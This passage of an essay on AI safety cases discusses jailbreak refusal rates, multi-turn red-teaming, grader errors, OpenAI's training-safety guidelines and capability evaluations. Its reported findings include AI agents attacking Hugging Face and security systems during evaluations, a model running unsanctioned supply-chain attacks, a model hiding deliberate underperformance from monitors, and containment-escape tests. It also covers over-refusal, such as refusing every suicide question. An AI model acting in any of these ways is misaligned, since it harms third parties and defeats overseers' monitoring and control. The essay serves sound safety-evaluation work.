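That delay depends on how the chance of success grows over time. In the worked example, the chance grows evenly from the start, so there is no delay. A universal jailbreak would immediately raise the added harm from $40 million a year to $360 million a year. One month at the higher rate would bring the year's total to about $67 million, above the $50 million threshold. To stay below the threshold, the developer would have to fix the problem within about 11 days. Whether the month is safe therefore depends partly on the model's capabilities.

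Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is better than no model. They also leave open how to handle attacks that take days or need only a few requests. This is a serious gap for cyber security, because someone who got one working attack on a common browser from a protected AI model would still have it after access was restricted a month later.

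### Gaps in safeguard tests

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how much time an attacker needs. If a user could rephrase a refused request ten times, with an independent 8.5% chance of success each time, they would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Other layers, such as filters and account checks, might stop them first, but the developer would have to test that separately.

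*Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, explains why such figures can mislead. It distinguishes tests of a model's capabilities from safety evaluations, which measure whether the model's responses make harm more or less likely. The criterion is whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input, and refusing is often wrong. Business Standard reports Anthropic's example of a model that scores well on refusals because it refuses every question about suicide, although a person in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help.

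A model that refused every cyber security request would also refuse defenders who are trying to repair flaws. Anthropic wants developers to measure harmful answers and unnecessary refusals together. Ryan quotes the company in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: "An appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal".

The other main problem is that testing with single prompts can miss harm that only becomes clear over a conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem innocent on its own, even though the whole conversation reveals a plan to exploit someone. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. This method is inexpensive to repeat,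 but it can't replace the paid red team because a simulated user may not be as persistent or inventive as a person with a strong motive.

Grading also adds errors. According to Business Standard, Anthropic cautions that an AI grader may rate an otherwise harmful answer as safe because it contains a warning. A grader that missed half of the harmful answers would make evading the safeguards appear to take about twice as long as it does. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

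Tests of what a model does on its own have similar gaps. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that imitated the original evaluation, and that Astra never did. But UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be accurate, since they come from different situations, but a safety case that cited only OpenAI's would be too reassuring.

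OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every situation. It describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what many people would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for comparing models, but they didn't give an accurate rate of bad behaviour, which is needed to estimate the remaining risk.

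### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training

Because Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI needed protections before release as well as after it. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, published on 28 September 2026, cover technical safeguards, how the company runs training, and investigations of incidents of model misbehavior. They don't cover the use of a finished model, inside the company or by the public.

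The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part. A developer should:

- check its training tasks so that it doesn't reward a model for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the training environment
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from monitors
- contain the model in isolated environments and test that containment repeatedly
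- monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run, and store records of their actions in a form that nobody can alter.

Evaluations have two main roles in these guidelines. The first is to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and training can't proceed if this exceeds set limits. This protects the rest of the evidence, since a model that recognises most of its tests may behave differently elsewhere. The second is to test the containment by having versions of the model from the current training run try to break out. A weak model's failure to escape would prove little about a stronger one, so the developer has to use its most capable versions and repeat the test as they improve. But the test is dangerous if the containment is faulty. OpenAI recommends a safety analysis beforehand, so the developer needs some idea of what the model can do before testing whether it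 can escape.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. These are useful checks against commercial pressure, but all these managers work for the company, so the veto would be a stronger safeguard if someone outside it also read the evidence.

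OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, alongside a safety review at each stage from research to public release. A company can require safety cases before it knows how to make them fully convincing, so the existence of an OpenAI safety case doesn't prove that it meets the standard of other industries.

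### Are capability evaluations now secondary?

There is a good argument that capability evaluations are less useful once a model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so a higher score for Astra's successor would not trigger a new category of protection. A perfect score on ExploitBench also leaves no room to measure further improvement. The most important open questions are now whether the safeguards work and whether the model behaves well, and testing its capabilities can't answer either. When Barrett and colleagues adapted DeepMind's case for a fictional robot company, they found little reason to keep the branch arguing that the model lacks the capability.

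However, the safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues relies on many claims about capability. It relies on expert judgement of capability tests to show that the assistant adds no serious risk by any route except the one the safeguards were tested on. It also uses capability tests to estimate the harm an unprotected assistant would cause. Even its argument that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use depends partly on two inability claims: that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself, and that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing.

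Those claims were plausible in 2025, but a safety case for Astra could not rely on them. OpenAI has concluded that Astra can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it can hide deliberate underperformance from monitors when pushed to do so. A developer who stopped testing capabilities after the Critical finding might never notice that other parts of its safety case had failed.

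OpenAI's proposals also depend on measuring capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and partly on other evaluations. Perplexity is a doubtful choice for a safety case because it doesn't measure whether a model could cause harm by a particular route. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

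Once a model has a dangerous capability, evaluations are still necessary but no longer enough to establish that it is safe. A safeguards argument requires them to measure how much the model helps, how quickly, and with how many requests, whereas an inability argument requires them to show only that the model is below a threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to providing these measurements than ExploitBench does, because it measured what novices achieved with and without models. A developer could repeat that design with a current model, record how many requests each participant made, and use the results to draw the success curves in the uplift model.
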